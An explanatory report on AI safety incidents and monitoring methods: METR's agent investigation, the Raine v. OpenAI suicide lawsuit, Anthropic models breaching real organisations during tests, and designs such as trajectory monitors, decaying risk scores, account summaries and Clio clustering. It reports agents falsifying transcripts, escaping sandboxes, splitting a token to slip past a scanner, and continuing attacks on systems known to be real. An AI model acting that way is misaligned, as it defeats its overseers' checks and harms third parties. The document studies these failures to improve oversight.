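OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

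Even the transcripts are imperfect evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to alter records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each covers.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The second case concerns a person in danger, and its facts are disputed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that OpenAI's software recorded his decline as it happened and that the company did nothing to interrupt it. Everything in this table is their allegation except the dates of his death and the lawsuit.

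| Date | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Adam begins to use ChatGPT regularly, mainly for schoolwork |
| December 2024 | He tells ChatGPT that he finds the possibility of suicide calming. The software flags two or three messages a week for self-harm |
| March 2025 | He spends an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The software recognises injuries in his photographs |
| Early April 2025 | The software flags more than 20 messages a week, and recognises fresh wounds in photographs on 4 April |
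| 11 April 2025 | His last photograph gets a self-harm score of 0%. He dies a few hours later |
| After his death | His parents search his devices and find the conversations |
| 26 August 2025 | They sue OpenAI |

The complaint alleges that the software flagged a total of 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The parents argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or sent messages to a human reviewer, but chose not to use these abilities for conversations about suicide.

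It is unclear from the paragraphs that give the scores how the family's lawyers obtained them. OpenAI's software may have stored them at the time, or the lawyers may have run the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards. The scores could have alerted someone only if they already existed in early 2025.

If the figures are right, the weekly count was more informative than any single score. If an account normally has 2.5 flagged messages a week and the flags are independent, a week with eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 235 weeks. A simple chart for this one account would have raised an alarm well before the count reached 20. Real flags tend to come in bunches, so false alarms would be more common than that.

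A chart of the share of messages flagged might have made the warning signs much less visible. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, according to the complaint. At that rate, 20 flags in a week would be about 0.4% of the messages.

The 0% score for the last photograph is the clearest example of the software's failure to combine evidence. A classifier given only the photograph may have registered an ordinary object. According to the parents, the account by then contained months of conversations that explained the photograph. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to analyse patterns across whole conversations, and that it would have revealed a user in crisis.

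In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility, calling the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the full chats show ChatGPT directing the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

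According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, whose terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The company says the complaint quotes the chats selectively and has given the court fuller logs under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying "to find fault in everyone else".

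OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help does not contradict the parents' claim about monitoring, because ChatGPT could have urged their son to seek help many times without any employee knowing. If the figure is correct, the chat history also contained more than 100 occasions on which the system treated him as someone who might be at risk.

No court has decided which account is right. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, including this one, and paused them until they had a trial judge. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a legal group that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court.

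### Breaches that Anthropic found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models breached three organisations, with the earliest breach in April.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | The earliest breaches take place during tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
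| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review old transcripts, finds signs of internet access and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner, Irregular, and the three organisations |
| 30 July | It discloses the incidents publicly |

The earliest breaches therefore went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic found them in about a day once it searched the same transcripts specifically for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off.

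The search covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. Reviewers choosing runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A targeted search was the only practical way to find them in a day.

The evidence was fairly plain once somebody opened the right transcript. In four of the six runs, which all affected the same company, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the target as a real system, but it continued the attack. In those runs it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

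Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. PyPI, a public library of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and by then the package had run on 15 real systems. The removal protected later users but did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done.

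A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular caused the incidents. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic argues that this makes the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. It also concedes that one model went further than it ideally should have.

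### What would have helped most

Clearer responsibility would probably have made the biggest difference at OpenAI. As at Tumbler Ridge, people had seen the warning signs and had to decide what action the signs justified. OpenAI estimates that the trajectory-level monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but someone would still have had to stop the test.

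Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working out who may stop a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Deciding who can approve a restart may matter as much as deciding who can stop a test, because in July OpenAI shut down the affected store but resumed testing within two days.

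Combining the signals would have helped the people who made those decisions. The sighting in May, the alert in June and the compromised store in July could each be explained narrowly, for example as a bug or an overenthusiastic hacking agent, but together they showed agents repeatedly escaping their sandboxes and helping one another do it. Passing a single file on the message board from one team to the next might have been enough to connect the three events.

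Faster review would have mattered most on 19 July. Within three hours of that day's alert, and well before responders began to stop the tests, agents had read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the security tool that raised the alarm. But the break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

Which safeguard was missing in the Raine case depends on facts that a court has yet to establish. If a self-harm score above 90% is rare, any one of the 23 alleged messages could have justified a human review, and OpenAI mainly lacked someone responsible for doing it. If thousands of accounts produce such scores every week, OpenAI would have needed to combine each account's scores over time to see that this one was getting worse. Either safeguard would have given someone a chance to intervene, but nobody can know whether that would have saved his life.

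Anthropic had the least need to combine signals, since a single transcript could reveal a breach. Reading transcripts as the tests ran could have limited the harm, and might have prevented some of Claude's attacks on one company, which spanned four separate runs. But assigning one person to confirm that the test machines were offline could have prevented all three incidents with far less work than reviewing 141,006 runs.

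## Methods that keep evidence together over time

OpenAI and Anthropic connected their records only after something had gone wrong. Several methods are designed to connect records while a system is still in use. They differ in what they store and for how long, so they can detect different problems.

| Method | Takes in | Remembers | Gives a person to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level monitor | Each step of one task | The task so far | An alert and the record of the task |
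| Running score | A little evidence from each session | One number per account or agent | A number |
| Account summary | The text of one account's sessions | A short summary of each session | A report with references to sessions |
| Clusters | Sessions from many accounts | Groups of similar sessions | A title and description for each group |
| Case file | Alerts from any source | Alerts, decisions and reasons | One history per account, agent or task |

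### Monitors that follow a whole task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the same problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never received the whole token.

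A check on single actions could approve each of those steps, whereas a trajectory-level monitor evaluates them as a sequence. In this case, the model's reasoning included an explicit intention to get around the scanner.

In another example, OpenAI had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked for submissions through GitHub, a public site for computer code, and the model followed those. It needed about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox that let it upload the results. A monitor that kept a record of the earlier attempts would have had more evidence than one that checked only the latest.

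OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

This arrangement suits an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest user. It would do little against a fraudster, who would tell the agent to continue, so a public product would also need to alert someone at the company. Even an honest user might approve a real problem after seeing many false alarms and wanting the task finished.

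To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It did not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The replays were inexact because the model acts partly at random and OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the environments. A replay without an alert might therefore mean the model behaved well that time.

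Some of the misses might deserve a higher rating. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource was missing and began logging in to other machines under the same user's name. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. In another, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated these cases by the damage done, its ratings would understate the danger of attempts that happened to fail.

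OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The monitor may be only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. OpenAI described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the tuning also made the monitor miss more.

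Repeatedly reading the record of a long task takes a lot of computation. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes). A monitor that reads the finished record once reads 500,000 tokens, while one that rereads the record so far after every step reads about 250 million. Checking every 50 steps cuts the total to about 5 million, but the agent can then take up to 50 steps before the monitor intervenes. Reusing earlier calculations would reduce the computation for either schedule.

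The monitor also keeps nothing in memory after a task ends. It treats each session as a new task, so it can't combine evidence from 60 slightly unusual sessions from one bank customer.

### Scores that fade

To remember an account between sessions, a company can keep a running score that fades with time:

S_t = λS_(t−1) + new evidence

S_t is the score on day t, and λ (lambda) is the share of the previous day's score that is carried over. With λ at 0.95, the score loses 5% a day. Apart from its scale, this is the same calculation as the exponentially weighted moving average used in control charts.

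Suppose the company sends an account to a reviewer when its score reaches 15. A novelist spends a day asking about poisons, which adds 10 points. Another customer is planning a crime and gains one point a day. The table shows how λ affects each account.

| λ | Time for a point to lose half its value | Left of the novelist's 10 points after 30 days | Highest score the planner can reach | Day on which the planner reaches 15 |
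|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 days | 0.4 | 10 | Never |
| 0.95 | 13.5 days | 2.1 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 7.4 | 100 | 17 |
| 1 | Never | 10 | No limit | 15 |

If the novelist has a second day of research 30 days after the first, the score rises to 12.1 with λ at 0.95 and to 17.4 with λ at 0.99. Only the second score is high enough to send this harmless customer to a reviewer. Shortening the memory to λ = 0.90 lowers the novelist's score further, but then the company never catches the planner.

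Someone who gains x points a day can never exceed x / (1 − λ). With λ at 0.95, a patient criminal who gains less than 0.75 points a day will never reach 15. The company could keep a second score with λ at 0.99 and a limit of 30. The novelist's 17.4 points would be well below that limit, while someone gaining 0.7 points a day would reach it after 56 days. The second score would take longer to trigger a review, and it would give innocent customers a new way to accumulate enough points for one.

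As in the bank example, sessions that make a problem less likely should subtract points, or heavy users will collect high scores by chance. This credit fades too, so a criminal who buys an old account doesn't benefit from years of the previous owner's honest use.

The score should fade with time rather than with each session. If it fell by 5% after every session, a customer with 10 points could ask 60 harmless questions in separate sessions in an afternoon and bring the score down to about 0.5.

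Storing one number for each of the 500,000 customers in the running example takes only a few megabytes. Most of the computation goes into running the classifier that produces the evidence. But a reviewer can judge almost nothing from a score of 17 alone, so the company has to keep the relevant sessions at least until their points have faded. Otherwise, nobody will be able to check the evidence behind its accusations.

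### What ChatGPT carries over from earlier chats

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously after signs of possible violence in recent chats, which also depends on memory. According to Bot Mutiny, the caution applies to information that could be misused. TecnoAndroid's Italian news report *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* adds that it can extend to questions that appear completely harmless.

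OpenAI has not defined these warning signs, and Bot Mutiny notes that the company is still working on how to recognise them reliably. How long counts as "recent" matters for the same reason as λ. A window of a few days would protect a novelist from lasting suspicion, but it might discard earlier evidence about someone whose plans develop over months.

Five months earlier, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) had described one way to carry such signs forward. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

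A note takes up more space than a score but preserves some of the meaning. For example, the note "The user described a plan to hurt a classmate" can change how ChatGPT should answer a question about the school's opening hours. ChatGPT can respond immediately, without a human reviewer, but a mistaken note can also affect its answers before anyone checks it.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations. Across several conversations, the safe-response performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, it improved by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many answers were still unsafe. A 50% relative improvement could mean that the share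 of safe answers rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because ChatGPT may treat a false note as background fact. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had small errors, or that about one in six notes got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. This suggests the notes do little harm to most people, but the average could hide serious harm to the few whom a note wrongly describes as dangerous.

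Even if a system remembers a warning sign, the company may not tell the right person in time. An October 2026 report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, mentioned by CNA, found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The alerts are a separate feature from the more cautious answers, but both depend on recognising that a situation is getting worse.

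### Summaries of one account

When Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer, it needed more than a short note to monitor how people used it. A request to click a button on a website might come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements. A reviewer can't tell which from a single click, but might be able to after seeing a thousand.

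*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic combines evidence from many interactions. A language model first summarises each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. Another step combines the summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on the overall pattern of use. Hundreds of summaries can fit into a language model's input at once, whereas the original interactions could not.

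The report divides the account's activity into types, analyses possible harms and assigns a level of harm, which determines whether human review is needed. It also cites representative interactions. A reviewer who agrees that the report suggests a violation reads those interactions along with a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful safeguard because the model might pick only interactions that support its conclusion.

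Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor defects. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically mentioned them.

Those percentages are for the first step. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings in the reports on whole accounts, but did not publish the results. They call the reports highly reliable indicators of how people use the system, but describe the method as early research.

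Reviewers normally open the original interactions only when a report looks suspicious, so they are more likely to catch a false accusation than a missed problem. The model can also leave out important details in the first step, because it summarises each interaction without seeing the others. It might omit a change of phone number as too ordinary to mention, even if a payment to a stranger in the next session would make it important. To find such omissions, the company would have to read the original interactions for a random sample of accounts with harmless reports.

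### Clusters across many accounts

Anthropic also groups similar conversations from different accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to note attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. Software converts the topic into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and then sorts the conversations into clusters. A language model gives each cluster a title and description and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. An analyst can start with a broad category such as writing and work down to thousands of narrower ones.

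Clusters can reveal problems that don't show up in any one account. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinating to generate spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Clio compares meaning, so it grouped some attempts that a search for matching text would have missed.

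Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to find weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats the language model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal problems that both the model and the classifiers miss.

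In the main published test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial chats with known topics into broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result is good evidence that Clio can map common subjects, but weaker evidence that it can find someone hiding a crime.

Clio was also cheap to run, at a cost Tamkin and colleagues estimated to be $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, the company in the running example would pay about $490 to process its million daily sessions, not including the cost of having people investigate the clusters.

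However, Clio would probably miss the bank account used to pass on stolen money. Because it groups sessions by subject, that customer's requests would join about 300,000 similar ones from other customers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a problem is absent. Anthropic therefore doesn't automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone.

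Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, the company presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies with the system. Wider access makes its privacy protections more important. When Anthropic uses the system to study general usage, it instructs the model to leave out private details, discards small clusters and has a model check the descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters in an earlier analysis of 5,000 conversations.

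In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether these protections would withstand a deliberate attack. They ran a copy of Clio on their own computers and added conversations designed to make it reveal information about someone else. In the most successful setting, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical chats, and nearly all their answers were correct. The attacker needed to know only the target's age, gender and one symptom. Fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio processed a larger collection.

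The experiment exposed no real users. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described further protections it was exploring, but questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice. Outside auditors failed to identify any users during the August pilot. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider someone who could both add conversations and read the published clusters. They favour formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any person, and name URANIA as a system that provides such guarantees. Tamkin and colleagues had thought this approach would be hard to apply to detailed written descriptions.

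The result also matters for monitoring because, if users can manipulate a language model's summary through what they write, a dishonest user might make an account look harmless. Sumers and colleagues already took precautions against attacks on their summariser, including keeping its exact instructions secret.

### Case files

A case file merges alerts about the same account, agent or task so that one reviewer sees them together. Without it, five alerts about one account might reach five different reviewers. If the company assigned alerts at random among its 50 reviewers, this would happen about 81% of the time.

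Sumers and colleagues describe account reports that keep some of this evidence together, but a case file can also hold evidence from outside the conversations. For the bank customer, it could contain the running score, complaints, the account that received the money, and any earlier decision with the reviewer's reasons. For an agent, it should include records from other systems the agent used. A case file for OpenAI's package store could have put the May sighting next to the June alert.

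Merging alerts may also shorten the queue. Suppose the weaker classifier's 10,000 daily flags come in groups of four, with each group from a single account. Merging them leaves 2,500 cases. If a reviewer can read four related sessions in the time it takes to read two unrelated ones, the company's 50 reviewers would have just enough time to clear the day's queue. If related sessions took as long to read as unrelated ones, the reviewers would still fall behind, because merging alerts doesn't reduce the amount of text they have to read.

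The file should include some sessions without the signal, because the 18 sessions with it would, on their own, make even a harmless bank customer look guilty. The company can give the reviewer the totals and a random sample of the other 42. An earlier reviewer's decision can also bias the next reviewer, who could read the new evidence before opening that decision.

If the company merges evidence by device, a family sharing a tablet may end up in one file, and a teenager's questions may count against a parent. If it merges only by account, someone with 30 accounts gets 30 small files. A cautious company could keep files separate when the link between them is uncertain, and tell the reviewer why it suspects a link. It also needs to let reviewers undo a mistaken merge and recalculate the score, so that evidence about a stranger doesn't stay in the total.

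### The dispute over linking sessions

All these methods except the single-task monitor require storing some data after a session ends, and most also require linking related sessions. The company therefore has to retain information about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Such records can leak, and staff or governments may later use them for other purposes.

Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose a system that keeps no lasting user identities or profiles, does not follow people between sessions, and leaves all decisions to human reviewers. They treat these limits as design requirements because the limits protect privacy and make monitoring more acceptable to institutions.

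The proposed system looks for four kinds of pattern in aggregate data:

- sudden changes in the volume or speed of output
- repeated use of very similar text or structure
- artificial characters or roles that persist across many interactions
- similar content spreading between platforms or settings

A system that keeps evidence together over time might detect a spam campaign that produces thousands of similar messages, even if each comes from a different account. It could also show that staff across an organisation increasingly rely on the same AI-written arguments. An employer could respond by changing the product or its policies, without needing to know which employees used those arguments most.

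The system could not detect the five bank accounts, because their few extra requests disappear in the normal daily variation. About 2,300 accounts would have to be involved to raise one day's total by three standard deviations, and even then the company would not know which ones. The system also could not detect that one person's messages about suicide were becoming more frequent, because it is designed not to keep a record of that person.

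Skumanich and Kim don't claim that their system can identify offenders, so its inability to do so limits its use but doesn't undermine its logic. The system must also recognise a persistent character or a repeated text without linking individual users, which is difficult in practice. Matching the text might work, but distinctive text can also identify its writer. Skumanich and Kim report no experiment, and they say that researchers still need to study how sensitive and robust the four indicators are.

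The case for linking sessions is strongest when the possible harm is severe and no single session reveals it. Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections for safety investigations. It drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and it lets authorised staff trace results to accounts, which they need to do to stop a coordinated group. Privacy then depends largely on access controls, which require users to trust the company. Some accounts are not analysed, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts with Anthropic rule out data retention.

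Deleting records sooner reduces the privacy risk but also weakens the evidence. If the bank keeps seven days of sessions, it has 14 from a typical customer. On a problem account, 14 sessions raise the odds that something is wrong from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 6,800, while 30 days of sessions would raise them to about even. The bank could delete the text after seven days and keep only the score, but a customer accused on day 30 would then have little chance of showing that the company had misunderstood an earlier conversation.

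A false accusation does less harm when the first response is mild. In the running example, a memory system that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless customers would affect about 500 people. More cautious answers would inconvenience them, but closing their accounts could leave them unable to pay their rent. The company could respond to a low score by making the assistant more cautious, require a person to read the original sessions before restricting an account, and let the customer appeal. Cautious answers can still do harm if they withhold advice that someone urgently needs, so the company should measure how often this happens.

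### Activity spread over several companies

A person can also divide suspicious activity among several AI companies so that no single company's records contain the whole pattern. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss misuse spread subtly across requests to different models.

Suppose the criminal in the bank example splits the same 60 sessions equally among three companies' assistants. Each company sees 20 sessions, which raise the odds of a problem from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 2,100, so each would be right to do nothing. If the companies combined their evidence, the odds would again be about even.

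Each company could share its running total of evidence without sharing the conversations. But the companies would need a common identifier, such as a phone number or payment card, to match totals for the same person. They would also have to measure evidence the same way and avoid counting one event twice. If one company made a mistake, the other two could also wrongly suspect the customer, and neither would have the conversation needed to correct it.
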